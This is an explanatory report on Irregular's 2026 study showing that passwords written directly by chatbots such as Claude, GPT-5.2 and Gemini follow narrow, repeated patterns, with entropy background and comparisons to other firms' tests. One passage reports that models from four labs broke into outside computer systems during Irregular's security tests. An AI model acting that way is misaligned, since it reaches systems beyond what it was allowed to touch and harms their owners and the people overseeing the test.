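# Passwords Generated by AI Chatbots: Irregular's February 2026 Study and What It Shows

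## What makes a password hard to guess

AI chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini will write a password on request. *Vibe Password Generation*, a February 2026 study by the security firm Irregular, found that these passwords look random but follow narrow patterns and sometimes repeat exactly. How much that matters depends on how attackers guess passwords and how one measures the difficulty of guessing.

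Each of these chatbots runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained to predict the next piece of text, called a token, from the text so far. A token is often a word or part of a word in ordinary prose, but often a single character in a random-looking password. The model gives every possible token a probability, the software around it draws one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. An LLM-generated password is one the model writes directly in this way, not one it copies from the output of a random-number program.

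### How services store passwords and how attackers guess them

A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes the typed password with the same function and compares the result with the stored hash.

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) rules for federal online services, call for a hashing function with three inputs: the password, a salt and a cost factor. The salt is a random value at least 32 bits long, which the site stores beside the hash. It gives two users with the same password different hashes. An attacker therefore can't use one precomputed table against every account and must start again on each, according to Flavio Copes' *Password authentication*, a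 guide for web programmers. The cost factor sets how much computing work each hash takes. The site does this work once per login, but an attacker has to repeat it for every guess.

Both measures make each guess slower, but they don't change how many guesses a given password needs. If the right password is tenth on the attacker's list, the attacker will find it after computing ten slow hashes.

Attackers guess passwords in two settings, which allow vastly different numbers of tries. In online guessing, they enter guesses on a live login page, so the site controls how fast they can guess. NIST caps consecutive failures at 100 per account, after which the site must disable the password. It chose this cap partly with six-digit codes in mind, because 100 tries at a million possible codes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The cap applies to each account, so an attacker with a long list of usernames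 can still try the most likely password on all of them, unless the site has other defences.

Offline guessing begins with a theft. The attacker copies the database of hashes and tests guesses against it on their own machines, where no login page can slow them down. NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the guidelines, puts the attackers' capacity at many billions of hashes per second. It concludes that a password facing this threat has to be orders of magnitude more complex than one facing only online guessing. A high cost factor lowers the rate, but many sites use weaker hashing than NIST recommends. (Irregular's cracking times assume a simple hash and no limit on attempts.)

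Attackers first try passwords from earlier breaches, dictionary words, and the small changes people make to satisfy a site's rules. NIST gives the example of a user who would have chosen "password". If the site requires a capital and a digit, that user is likely to choose "Password1", or "Password1!" if it also requires a symbol. NIST therefore tells sites to drop such rules. It asks instead for length (at least 15 characters where the password is the only proof of identity) and a blocklist of common and leaked passwords. These checks apply only to the finished password, so a 16-character string that a machine gave to thousands of people would pass the length check, and would pass the blocklist until somebody noticed it and added it.

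### Shannon entropy and the 98-bit benchmark

Security engineers usually express the strength of a password as entropy, in bits. The measure comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Take a random choice with n possible outcomes, whose probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. Its Shannon entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

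Rare outcomes are more surprising than common ones, and the entropy H is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by how often it occurs. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

Shannon derived the formula from three requirements. Small changes in the probabilities should change H only slightly. More equally likely outcomes should mean a higher H. And splitting one choice into successive choices should leave the total the same. The last requirement is the useful one for passwords, since a generator usually builds them one character at a time. Shannon's example has three outcomes with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Choosing among all three at once gives 1.46 bits. The same choice can be made in two steps. The first step is a fair coin toss between the first outcome and the other two, which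 is worth 1 bit. The second step, needed only half the time, is a choice between the remaining two at odds of two to one, which is worth 0.92 bits. Half of 0.92 is 0.46, so the total is again 1.46 bits.

When all n outcomes are equally likely, the formula reduces to log₂ n, the highest value possible for n outcomes. *Generating 56-bit passwords using Markov Models (and Charles Dickens)* (Clements, 2015) gives the example of a random pick from 1,024 passwords, which has 10 bits of entropy because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

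Irregular assumes that each character of a random password is drawn from a set of 70, made up of 26 capital letters, 26 lowercase letters, 10 digits and 8 symbols. Each character adds log₂ 70, or about 6.13, bits of entropy, so a 16-character password has about 98 bits and a 20-character password has about 123. There are roughly 3.3 × 10²⁹ possible 16-character passwords, and an attacker would have to try half of them on average.

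Clements cites a suggestion by the researchers Joseph Bonneau and Stuart Schechter that 56 bits might be adequate for some time against offline guessing, provided the site uses a slow hash. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing, so a 98-bit password takes more than four trillion times as much work as a 56-bit one. Passwords that people choose for themselves are much weaker. In Bonneau's analysis of more than 65 million Yahoo passwords, as Clements reports it, the weakest quarter were only as hard to guess as a random 17.6-bit password, which is slightly weaker than three characters drawn at random from a set of 77.

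### Why strength depends on the process

The 98-bit figure holds only if the generator is equally likely to pick any of the 70 characters for each position, and earlier characters don't help predict later ones.

Uneven odds lower the entropy, since the maximum requires equal probabilities. Dependence between characters also lowers it, but is harder to notice. Suppose a generator picks the first character fairly from the 70 and then fills the other 15 places by moving along a fixed list, so that the first character determines the rest. Over many passwords, all 70 characters would appear equally often at each position, so someone who counted them might calculate 6.13 bits for each position and 98 bits for the whole password. But the generator can produce only 70 different passwords, so its true entropy is 6.13 bits in total. Shannon proved the general rule that the entropy of a joint outcome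 is at most the sum of the entropies of its parts, and equals the sum only when the parts are independent.

Trusted password generators have failed to meet the first condition. NIST adopted a scheme for random pronounceable passwords in 1993, and a year later Ravi Ganesan and Chris Davies published an attack on generators of this kind. Clements explains that the scheme was more likely to produce some passwords than others, so attackers can gain an advantage by trying the likelier ones first.

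Nobody can therefore determine entropy from a single password. Suppose a fair generator happens to produce a certain 16-character jumble, and a broken machine prints that same jumble every time. The first process has 98 bits of entropy and the second has zero, and an attacker who knows about the broken machine needs only one guess. NIST's *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* defines entropy relative to what an observer knows before seeing the outcome. A cautious designer assumes that the attacker knows the whole process. Clements does so for a generator that uses the letter patterns of *A Tale of Two Cities*, assuming that the attacker has the whole novel and that security depends entirely on the random bits the generator consumes.

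This limits strength meters, which are programs that estimate a password's strength from its characters and from known human habits, such as dictionary words and common formats. They flag "Password1!" well because their programmers knew about that habit. For an unfamiliar jumble, a meter can use only the characters, and it will usually return a figure close to the one for a fair random draw. NIST similarly notes that entropy is easy to calculate when the probabilities are known but hard to estimate for passwords that users choose.

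Many passwords from one generator give far more information about it than a single password does. If a generator had 98 bits of entropy, the chance of any repeat among 50 of its passwords would be about 4 in 10²⁷. One repeat among 50 is therefore close to proof that the generator has less than 98 bits of entropy, regardless of how a strength meter scores each password.

### Min-entropy and the attacker's first guess

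Shannon entropy is an average, and an average can hide one very likely outcome. For this reason cryptographers often prefer min-entropy, which depends on the most probable outcome alone:

H_min = −log₂ (the largest of the probabilities)

If a process has a min-entropy of H bits, its most likely outcome has a probability of 2⁻ᴴ, so an attacker's first guess succeeds at most that often. NIST calls min-entropy a very conservative measure and uses it to assess sources of randomness. *Discussion on the Full Entropy Assumption of the SP 800-90 Series* (Buller, Kaufer and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a lower bound on entropy, since it is never higher than Shannon entropy. The two measures are equal when every outcome is equally likely, so a 16-character password drawn uniformly at random has 98 bits by either one.

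They differ when some passwords are much more likely than others. For example, a generator might return one password half the time and each of a thousand others 0.05% of the time.

| Measure | Lopsided generator | Fair choice among 63 passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 5.98 bits | 5.98 bits |
| Min-entropy | 1 bit | 5.98 bits |
| Chance that the first guess succeeds | 50% | 1.6% |
| Average guesses needed, best order | about 251 | 32 |

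The two generators have the same Shannon entropy, but the lopsided one is weaker against an attacker who makes one guess per account. Its most likely password opens half the accounts, and no attempt limit stops a single try. An attacker set on one particular account also succeeds on the first guess half the time, but if that guess fails, a thousand equally likely passwords remain, which raises the average to about 251 guesses. Shannon entropy, read as a count of guesses, can therefore mislead in either direction. Min-entropy describes the risk to the unluckiest users, which matters more when an attacker can choose among many victims.

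### How a password manager makes a password

A password manager is a program that generates and stores passwords for the user. Its passwords reach the 98-bit benchmark only if it generates them correctly. According to Irregular, a mistake in the seed, the source of entropy, the random-number algorithm or the mapping to characters can let attackers recover passwords.

The operating system first gathers unpredictable events from the machine. Some computers have dedicated hardware for this; others use system data, precise timings or the user's mouse movements. *How Random is Your RNG?* gives the timing variation of an unstable oscillator as a common practical source. NIST warns that if the source fails, no other component can make up for the missing entropy.

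The system uses these events to form a seed, a starting value that nobody can feasibly guess, and feeds it to a cryptographically secure pseudorandom number generator (CSPRNG). The CSPRNG is deterministic, so the same seed always produces the same output. It is secure because someone without the seed cannot feasibly predict the next number, even after seeing many earlier ones. The CSPRNG can turn a short seed into as many numbers as the computer needs, but it adds no entropy, so a password can never have more entropy than the seed.

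The password manager then turns the numbers into characters, and a careless programmer can introduce a bias at this step. Computers usually produce random numbers in bytes, each with 256 possible values, and 256 does not divide evenly by 70. If the program divides each byte by 70 and uses the remainder to pick a character, 46 of the characters correspond to four byte values each and the other 24 to only three. The first group then turns up a third more often. The bias is mild, lowering the Shannon entropy of a 16-character password by about 0.2 bits and its min-entropy by about 2 bits. The standard fix is to discard any byte value of 210 or above and draw again, which leaves exactly three values for every character.

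The program repeats the draw with a new number for each position and saves the finished password so that the user doesn't have to memorise it. NIST requires sites to allow password managers and cites research showing that the managers make stronger passwords more likely, particularly when they include a generator.

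## What Claude, GPT and Gemini produced in Irregular's tests

A chatbot that writes a password directly does not use a secure random number generator. Irregular, which tested passwords written this way, is an Israeli company that examines AI models for the labs that build them. It was founded in 2023 and used to be called Pattern Labs, according to the business newspaper Calcalist. Its staff simulate cyberattacks to find out what an attacker could do with a model and how well the model resists attack. The company announced $80 million in funding in September 2025 (Irregular, 2025).

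Irregular has ties to all three labs whose chatbots it tested. Its self-description, *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, lists evaluations that OpenAI cited when it released o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, a white paper written with Anthropic, and a Google DeepMind paper whose researchers used Irregular's platform. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had 50 employees and its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

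These ties could bias Irregular either way. It has reason to go easy on the labs because it depends on them for business, but also to make flaws look serious because it sells AI security. However, it published 50 passwords from each of three models, so anyone can check its counts.

Irregular became better known in the summer of 2026 because models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into outside computer systems during security tests it ran in May. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular traced all four cases to the same issue. OpenAI blamed a misconfigured test environment, which had live internet access even though the models' instructions described a simulation. According to Globes, Irregular accepted part of the responsibility. The episode raises questions about how the firm contains the models it tests, but it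 came three months after the password study and doesn't affect the lists printed there.

### How the findings appeared

Irregular first gave its findings to the British broadcaster Sky News, which published them on 18 February 2026 in *Are you using an AI-generated password?*, an article by its technology correspondent, Manthorpe (2026). Irregular then published its own, longer report.

*AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn* (2026), an entry dated the same day in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, classed the finding as an incident, meaning that harm had already happened. The entry's explanation, written by an AI, is that people may already be using such passwords. It doesn't identify anyone whose account was broken into.

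### How Irregular ran the tests

Irregular sent each model the prompt "Please generate a password." 50 times, each time in a new conversation. Earlier answers therefore couldn't influence later ones, and the 50 answers resemble what 50 people would get if each asked once.

The researchers reached Claude Opus 4.6 through AWS Bedrock, an Amazon service that lets programmers send text to a model. Claude's own website and apps add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from Anthropic that the user doesn't see. Bedrock leaves it out, and Irregular warns that Claude may behave slightly differently as a result. For GPT-5.2 the researchers used OpenAI's equivalent service for programmers. Their printed Gemini list comes from Gemini 3 Flash, the faster and cheaper of Google's two Gemini 3 models. (The larger one, Gemini 3 Pro, attached a warning to its password.)

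All these runs used a temperature of 0.7. Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before each draw. Values below 1 sharpen them, so the most likely characters come up even more often. A coding agent chose 0.7 when it wrote the test scripts for Irregular's researchers, who noticed only later. The choice seems to have mattered little, since Claude's most common password also came up repeatedly at the highest temperature available for Claude.

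Several news outlets describe a more demanding prompt. TechRadar's *Don't trust AI to come up with a strong new password* says Irregular asked each chatbot for 16-character passwords with symbols, numbers and mixed-case letters. Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Passwords Are Apparently Quite Easy to Crack* says the same and adds that some requests were for passphrases. TechSpot gives the length as 6 characters, almost certainly a mistake for 16.

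The printed passwords fit the short prompt better. Only 33 of Claude's 50 have exactly 16 characters, and the others have 14 or 15. Gemini's range from 14 to 18. GPT-5.2's range from 16 to 24, and 35 have exactly 20, which would be a strange response to a request for 16. Irregular may have tried both prompts, but its report labels the lists with the short one.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Claude's 50 answers contain only 30 different passwords. One of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appears 18 times. Three others appear twice each, and the remaining 26 appear once.

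Some press accounts garbled these counts. TechSpot wrote that there were 20 duplicates, "18 of which were the exact same string". The 50 answers contained 30 different passwords, so 20 answers repeated an earlier one. The most common password appeared 18 times including its first appearance, so it accounts for only 17 of those repeats, and three passwords that each appeared twice account for the rest. ITPro's *Using AI to generate passwords is a terrible idea, experts warn* correctly reports 30 unique passwords and one that came up 18 times.

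Gizmodo wrongly reported that the researchers asked Claude for "50 unique passwords". They asked for one password in each conversation, and Claude could not see its answers from the others, so the repeats do not show that it ignored an instruction.

Claude gave its most common password in 18 of 50 answers, or 36%. If that is the true rate, the min-entropy of Claude's answers to this prompt is about 1.5 bits, compared with 98 for a 16-character password chosen uniformly at random. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 50%. Even at 24%, an attacker who knew the most common password could open roughly one in four accounts with passwords made this way, using one guess on each.

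The passwords that differ from the favourite don't differ by much. These four are typical:

- `G7$kL9#mQ2xP!vN4`
- `G7$kL9#mW2&xQ4!p`
- `j7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!`
- `g7#Lm9$kQ2&xP4!`

The `j7` password, which appears twice, matches the most common password except that its first letter is different and the final `w` is missing. The second character is a 7 in 46 of the 50 answers. Twenty-six answers begin with `G`, and all 26 continue with `7$kL9#m`. The chance that two randomly drawn passwords share their first eight characters is about 1 in 576 trillion.

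Irregular also points out how few different characters Claude used. `L`, `9`, `m`, `2`, `$` and `#` appear in every password, while `5` and `@` each appear in only one. The 50 passwords contain 778 characters in total, but only 33 different ones. A fair generator choosing from 70 characters would have used each about 11 times and almost certainly missed none.

Ignoring case, 14 of the 26 letters of the alphabet appear at least once. Irregular's statement that most letters never appeared, which several outlets repeated, is true only if capital and lowercase letters count separately, in which case 30 of 52 are missing.

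### The other Claude sample

Manthorpe's Sky News article gives figures from a different batch of 50 Claude passwords. Only 23 were distinct, and `K9#mPx$vL2nQ8wR` came up 10 times. Malwarebytes' *AI-generated passwords are a security risk* (2026) repeated those numbers a day later. Press accounts therefore give two sets of figures for Claude because they describe different batches, not because one set is a misprint.

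Manthorpe doesn't say which Claude model wrote the batch. The article prints four of the passwords, and none of them is in the Opus 4.6 list. Three of the four are:

- `K9#mPx$vL2nQ8wR`
- `K9#mP2$vL5nQ8@xR`
- `K9$mPx2vL#nQ8wFs`

An earlier model probably wrote the Sky News passwords. They look more like the output of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which Irregular gives `K7#mP9` as a common opening, but this resemblance is the only evidence.

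The Sky News batch has fewer different passwords than the Opus 4.6 list, but its most common password makes up 20% of answers, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6. An attacker with one guess per account would therefore do better against the Opus 4.6 passwords. An attacker who could try every password in the sample would need a shorter list for the Sky News batch.

Sky News also checked the finding. The first password its journalists got from Claude was `K9#mPx@4vLp2Qn8R`, which begins with the same six characters as the most common password in Irregular's batch. A fair generator would match those six characters only once in about 118 billion tries, so even this one password supports the claim that Claude repeated the same pattern for different users, though it can't show how often.

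Online strength meters missed the pattern, as expected, because they check only one password at a time. One that Sky News used estimated that a computer would need 129 million trillion years to crack a Claude password. For the first password Irregular got from Opus 4.6, the meter in KeePass, a widely used password manager, gave a rating of around 100 bits, and an open-source meter called zxcvbn estimated that cracking it would take centuries.

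### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash

Most of GPT-5.2's answers contained three to five passwords, and the 50 conversations produced 135 in total. Irregular printed only the first password from each answer. This makes the sample cleaner, because a model generates its second suggestion with the first already in context and may make it different as a result. But the list provides little evidence about the passwords of users who pick a later suggestion.

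Of the 50 first passwords, 44 begin with `v`. Irregular says that almost half of those continue with `Q`, and ITPro quotes the phrase, but the list has 25, which is 57% of the 44 and exactly half of the 50. The resemblance often runs much further than two characters. Twenty passwords begin `vQ7!mZ2`, and these two are identical for their first 19 characters:

- `vQ7!mZ2#pL9@tR5$wX8^`
- `vQ7!mZ2#pL9@tR5$wX8&nC3`

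One password, `vK7!pQ2#Lm9@tR4$`, appears twice in the list of 50. Irregular's report doesn't mention this repeat. It is the only exact one, but a single repeat in a list that short is enough to rule out a fair generator.

Gemini 3 Flash began 21 of its 50 passwords with `k` and 20 with `K`, for a total of 41, or 82%. Irregular wrote that "almost half" start with one or the other. That would be accurate for each letter separately, which may be what Irregular meant. Of the 50 passwords, 26 begin with either `kP9` or `K#7v`.

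The Gemini list contains no exact repeats, only near misses. `kP9#vR2!mZ6*qT4$` is in the list, and so is the same password without the final `$`. Another pair differs in a single digit:

- `kP9#vL2!mX7*qR5$`
- `kP9#vL2!mX7*qR4$`

Manthorpe writes that ChatGPT and Gemini were slightly less regular than Claude but still produced repeated passwords. The printed list for GPT-5.2 contains one pair of identical passwords, while the list for Gemini 3 Flash contains none. Irregular may have seen repeats in other runs.

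| In 50 passwords | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different passwords | 30 | 49 | 50 |
| Appearances of the most common one | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Most common first character | `G` (26) | `v` (44) | `k` (21), `K` (20) |
| Length in characters | 14–16 | 16–24 | 14–18 |
| Passwords containing `@` | 1 | 50 | 6 |
| Passwords containing `*` | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| Passwords with a repeated character | 0 | 0 | 1 |

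The top row is not a ranking of safety. A generator that chose among 2,000 passwords with equal probability would get through 50 draws without a repeat more than half the time, yet an attacker could try all 2,000 instantly against a stolen database. Fifty draws are enough to reveal a favourite as strong as Claude's, but they can't distinguish a weak generator with a few thousand likely answers from a good one. The evidence against GPT-5.2 and Gemini is mostly the shared openings and near misses in their passwords. Irregular tried to quantify such patterns by estimating entropy, and got about 27 bits for the Claude list and about 20 for one GPT-5.2 password.

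The symbols vary from model to model. Every GPT-5.2 password contains an `@`, but only one Claude password does. Irregular noticed that Claude never used an asterisk and suggested that this is because Claude formats its answers in Markdown, where asterisks mark bold and italic text. GPT-5.2 avoided the asterisk too, but Gemini 3 Flash put one in 43 of its 50 passwords, so the explanation, if correct, evidently doesn't apply to every chatbot.

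### Repeated characters and missing vowels

None of Claude's 50 passwords contains the same character twice. Irregular calls this very unlikely for random passwords and suggests that Claude avoided repeats because they look less random.

The odds are easy to work out for a 16-character password drawn from a set of 70. The first character can be anything. The second differs from it with probability 69/70, the third differs from both with probability 68/70, and so on down to 55/70 for the last. The chance that all 16 are different is the product:

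(69/70) × (68/70) × … × (55/70) ≈ 0.16

About one in six passwords from a fair generator has no repeated character, so a user who got one would have no reason to be suspicious. But all 50 of Claude's passwords had no repeated character, when a fair generator would be expected to produce about 8 such passwords in 50. Allowing for the shorter passwords in Claude's list, the chance of a fair generator producing 50 out of 50 is about 1 in 10³⁸. Even if each of the 30 different passwords is counted only once, the chance is about 1 in 10²².

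None of the passwords in GPT-5.2's list repeats a character either, although they are longer, which makes repeats more likely. Only about 5% of random 20-character passwords would have no repeats. Only one of Gemini 3 Flash's passwords repeats a character, `k9#vL2!mP9R&zQ5*`, which has two 9s. Gizmodo reported zero repeats for the chatbots in general, but Irregular made that claim only about Claude.

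The 150 passwords also contain only one vowel in total, a lowercase `u` in a Gemini password. Vowels make up 10 of the 70 characters in Irregular's set, so passwords of the same lengths chosen uniformly at random from that set would have contained roughly 360 vowels.

Both habits are clear signs that no fair generator made these passwords, but neither weakens them much by itself. An otherwise fair generator of 16-character passwords would lose only 2.7 of its 98 bits by never repeating a character, or about 3.6 by leaving out the vowels. The serious losses come from the regular order of the characters. An attacker who knows only that Claude never repeats a character still faces an impossible search. But half of Claude's passwords begin `G7$kL9#m`, and an attacker who knows this has eight fewer characters to guess for that half.

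### Passwords on sticky notes

Irregular also tested Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, through its web interface with Gemini 3 in "Thinking" mode. The researchers asked for a picture of a sticky note on a monitor with a secure password written on it. The image usually showed "correct horse battery staple", the password from an xkcd comic on password strength. The comic recommends strings of random common words because people can remember them, but this string is so famous that any competent attacker would try it early.

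Irregular suggests that the model associated passwords on monitors with poor security. The comic's fame alone may explain the output, since its four words are probably the internet's best-known example of a supposedly secure password.

When the researchers instead asked the model to choose a random password and write it on a sticky note, the images usually showed strings like those in Gemini's text answers. That would make sense if Gemini 3 chose the password as text before the image generator drew it. Irregular shows examples of these patterns carrying over into images but gives no counts, so the exact frequency is unknown.

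## Whether other models and other tests show the same weakness

Irregular tested models from three companies with one short prompt. Other security firms have examined passwords generated by other models, both before and after February 2026, and also found them predictable. Their figures differ widely, partly because they measured different things.

### Trail of Bits in 2024

*Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster*, an August 2024 blog post from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, gave an early warning of the problem. It describes asking ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o) and Claude Sonnet for code to set up a Windows machine on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Both wrote an administrator password directly into the code, though Claude added a reminder to change it.

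Trail of Bits asked ChatGPT and Claude for random passwords. ChatGPT could have run a program to make them, but instead wrote a list as ordinary text. Claude answered one wording of the request properly, but made up passwords itself when the wording changed slightly. Trail of Bits predicted that anyone else who asked ChatGPT would probably get the same list. Its post reports no repeated trials, so this was an inference from how LLMs work. Irregular later tested the idea in 50 separate conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, which gave the same password in 18 of them.

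The author also asked both chatbots for a program that generates passwords. Such a program can be secure, because the computer makes the random choices and the LLM only writes the code. But both chatbots used Python's `random` module, which is meant for simulations and games. Trail of Bits warned that the module takes its seed from the current time, so an attacker could easily regenerate every password the program might have made in the past year. If the seed were the time in whole seconds, a year would have only about 31.5 million possible seeds.

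On an ordinary computer, however, the module takes its seed from the operating system's secure random source. According to a design document from Python's developers, version 3.5, released years before the post, uses 2,500 bytes from that source. That allows far too many possible seeds for anyone to search. Henley's *Random Notes About Python's Random Module* explains that Python uses the time, the process number and a second clock only when the system has no such source.

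The advice to avoid the module is still correct. Python's official documentation warns against using it for security and recommends the `secrets` module. As Henley explains, an attacker who sees enough of the generator's output can copy its internal state and predict everything that follows. The state holds about 20,000 bits and each password character reveals about 6, so the attacker would need at least 200 or so 16-character passwords from the same run. The flaw is therefore a risk for a company that creates hundreds of accounts at once, but hardly one for a person who generates a single password.

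### Kaspersky's strength test

For World Password Day, the antivirus company Kaspersky (2025) published a test of passwords from ChatGPT, Meta's Llama and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Alexey Antonov, who leads its data science team, generated 1,000 passwords and ran them through a strength-testing algorithm he had developed in 2024. ChatGPT's passwords failed 33% of the time, Llama's 87% and DeepSeek's 88%. Kaspersky named no model versions, so these results can't be tied to particular releases. The company also sells a password manager, which it recommends in the announcement.

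The sample was evidently larger than 1,000 passwords, although the announcement can be read as giving that as the total. SecurityBrief UK quotes Antonov describing a chart of 1,000 passwords from ChatGPT alone. Malay Mail reports that 13 characters each appeared more than 700 times in that chart, for a total of over 9,100 characters. If ChatGPT had generated only a third of 1,000 passwords, at 12 characters each, they would contain only about 4,000 characters.

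Antonov's algorithm, a strength meter trained by machine learning, estimates how well a password would resist known cracking methods. Antonov applied it to passwords in general and found that almost 60% could be cracked within an hour on modern graphics processors. Like other meters, it can't detect repeated passwords, so the password Claude generated 18 times would probably pass every time.

The high failure rates for Llama and DeepSeek reflect a cruder fault than the one Irregular found. Both models often took ordinary words and replaced letters with digits or symbols. DeepSeek produced `B@n@n@7` and `P@ssw0rd!23`, and Llama produced `S1mP1eL1on` and `P@ssw0rd1`. Cracking programs have tried these substitutions for decades, so a password meter catches them easily.

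ChatGPT avoided dictionary words, and two-thirds of its passwords passed. Yet Kaspersky's own examples, as the two outlets print them, suggest that many of those passes were undeserved:

- `qLUx@^9Wp#YZ`
- `YLU@x#Wp9q^Z`
- `LU#@^9WpYqxZ`

All three passwords contain the same 12 characters in a different order. Kaspersky may have picked them because they were alike, but a generator that chose characters at random would almost never produce even one such pair in 1,000 passwords. Twelve different characters can be arranged in about 479 million ways, so an attacker who knew the set would face at most 29 bits of uncertainty, compared with about 74 for 12 characters chosen at random from a set of 70.

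Kaspersky also counted how often each character appeared, since a good generator should use all characters about equally. DeepSeek's passwords had the most even distribution of the three models and ChatGPT's the least, nearly the reverse of the strength results. An even distribution is a poor guide to strength, because a model that disguises a wide range of dictionary words can still use the whole keyboard fairly evenly.

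Another of Kaspersky's complaints, that many passwords lacked a symbol or digits, is weak because fair generators leave them out just as often. Kaspersky reported this for 26% of ChatGPT's passwords, 32% of Llama's and 29% of DeepSeek's. A fair generator drawing 12 characters from Irregular's set of 70 would leave out digits or symbols about 36% of the time, and one drawing from all 94 printable keyboard characters would do so about 27% of the time.

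### GitGuardian's 40 models

The broadest test so far came in 2026 from GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked passwords and keys and sells tools to prevent such leaks. After reading Irregular's report, its researchers collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models by 11 providers, 8,000 in total. They wanted to learn whether the patterns in a model's passwords are distinctive enough to identify them in public code, and later used the sample to scan GitHub.

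Claude Opus 4.6 repeated passwords more than any other model. Only 35% of its passwords, or about 70 out of 200, were unique. For the open models Qwen, Llama and Gemma, the share was between 50% and 60%. Models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family never repeated a password.

Sample size alone could explain most of the gap between this 35% and the 60% in Irregular's sample, where 30 of 50 Opus 4.6 passwords were different. Repeats become more common as a sample grows. A generator that picked at random from 100 equally likely passwords would return about 40 different ones in 50 tries, or 79%, but only about 87 in 200 tries, or 43%. These percentages are comparable only between samples of the same size.

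Nearly all the models followed the same rhythm, repeating a capital letter, a digit, a symbol and a lowercase letter with slight variations. Many also reused longer fragments:

| Model | Fragment | Share of its passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | `Gx#8dL` | 96% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | `x7#pL9` | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | `7!` | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | `vQ7!mZ` | 6% |

A fair generator of 16-character passwords would include any given six-character fragment about once in 11 billion passwords. Even GPT-5.2's 6% is far higher than chance would produce.

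Some fragments appeared in passwords from more than one company's models. The pair `L2` turned up in passwords from 10 of the 11 providers, at an average rate of 27%, while a fair generator would include it in about 0.3%. The fragment `#kL9` appeared in passwords from Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI models, at an average rate of 13%. An attacker could therefore sometimes guess better than chance without knowing which model generated a password.

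GitGuardian found that xAI's models often wrote passwords that did not look random, such as `SecureKey789!`, and that resembled the weak ones people choose. These are closer to what Kaspersky saw from Llama and DeepSeek a year earlier.

### Why a model that never repeats can still be weak

The GPT-5 family's perfect score means that none of its passwords repeated, but passwords can all be different and still be predictable. A program that returned `password001`, `password002` and `password003` in order would also never repeat itself, and anyone who had seen the first two passwords could predict the third.

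A sample of 200 passwords, like Irregular's 50, is too small to rule out a weak generator, because even one that chooses at random can easily produce that many without a repeat. A generator that picked from a million equally likely passwords, or about 20 bits, would produce 200 different ones about 98% of the time. With 95% confidence, 200 passwords without a repeat rule out only generators that pick from fewer than about 6,600 equally likely passwords, or 12.7 bits.

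The shared fragments are more informative than the number of different passwords. Llama 3.3 70B would have produced between 100 and 120 different passwords at the uniqueness rate GitGuardian reports for Llama models, yet 192 of its 200 answers contained the same six characters. GPT-5.2's fragments are less extreme, but `7!` still appeared in half of its passwords, about 170 times the rate expected from a fair generator of 16-character passwords.

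### Where GitGuardian and Irregular disagree

Irregular and GitGuardian tested some of the same models, but their results differ too much to reflect one fixed pattern. GitGuardian reports that Claude Opus passwords always began with a lowercase letter. In Irregular's list from Opus 4.6, 30 of 50 began with a capital, including the most common one, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`. That password made up 36% of Irregular's sample but, if GitGuardian's description is right, never appeared among GitGuardian's 200.

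| | Irregular | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords per model | 50 | 200 |
| Claude Opus: began with a capital | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2: exact repeats | one pair | none |
| GPT-5.2: contained `7!` | 90% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2: contained `vQ7!mZ` | 42% | 6% |

Chance can't explain the differences in the Claude row or the last two GPT-5.2 rows. The conflict over repeats is milder. If both GPT-5.2 samples came from the same process, a repeat among 50 passwords but none among 200 would happen at most about 2% of the time.

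GitGuardian writes "claude-opus" without a version number when it describes the first letter, so it may have pooled several Opus models. Pooling wouldn't explain the conflict with Irregular's finding, because passwords from all of the pooled models would need to begin in lower case, and Irregular gives `K7#mP9` as a common opening for Opus 4.5.

A difference in setup is the more likely cause. Irregular published its prompt and settings, but GitGuardian's report gives neither. A prompt that asks for 20 characters, or a system prompt that tells the model to return only the password, could change which password Claude produces most often. The two may also have counted answers differently. Irregular kept only the first of GPT-5.2's suggestions in each answer. If GitGuardian also counted the later ones, it would probably find more variety and fewer passwords that start the same way.

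Both Claude samples show traces of the same habits. GitGuardian trained a simple text-imitating program on its Opus 4.6 passwords, and the program's output begins `k7$Lm9#Q`. Nine of Irregular's 50 passwords begin `k7#`, and two of those begin `k7#Lm9$pQ`, nearly the same opening with the symbols swapped and one letter added. The model seems to reuse the same characters and sequences, while the setup influences which sequence appears most often.

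So the general finding holds across tests much better than any particular number does. An attacker who tried the most common password from Irregular's list on accounts with passwords made under GitGuardian's conditions would open none of them. To exploit a password that a model repeats often, an attacker needs samples made in roughly the way the victims made theirs. Those samples are easy to get when the victims used a popular chatbot and a short, obvious request, but harder when their prompts were long or unusual. For the same reason, the 36% figure shouldn't be quoted as the chance that Claude gives any user the most common password from Irregular's list.

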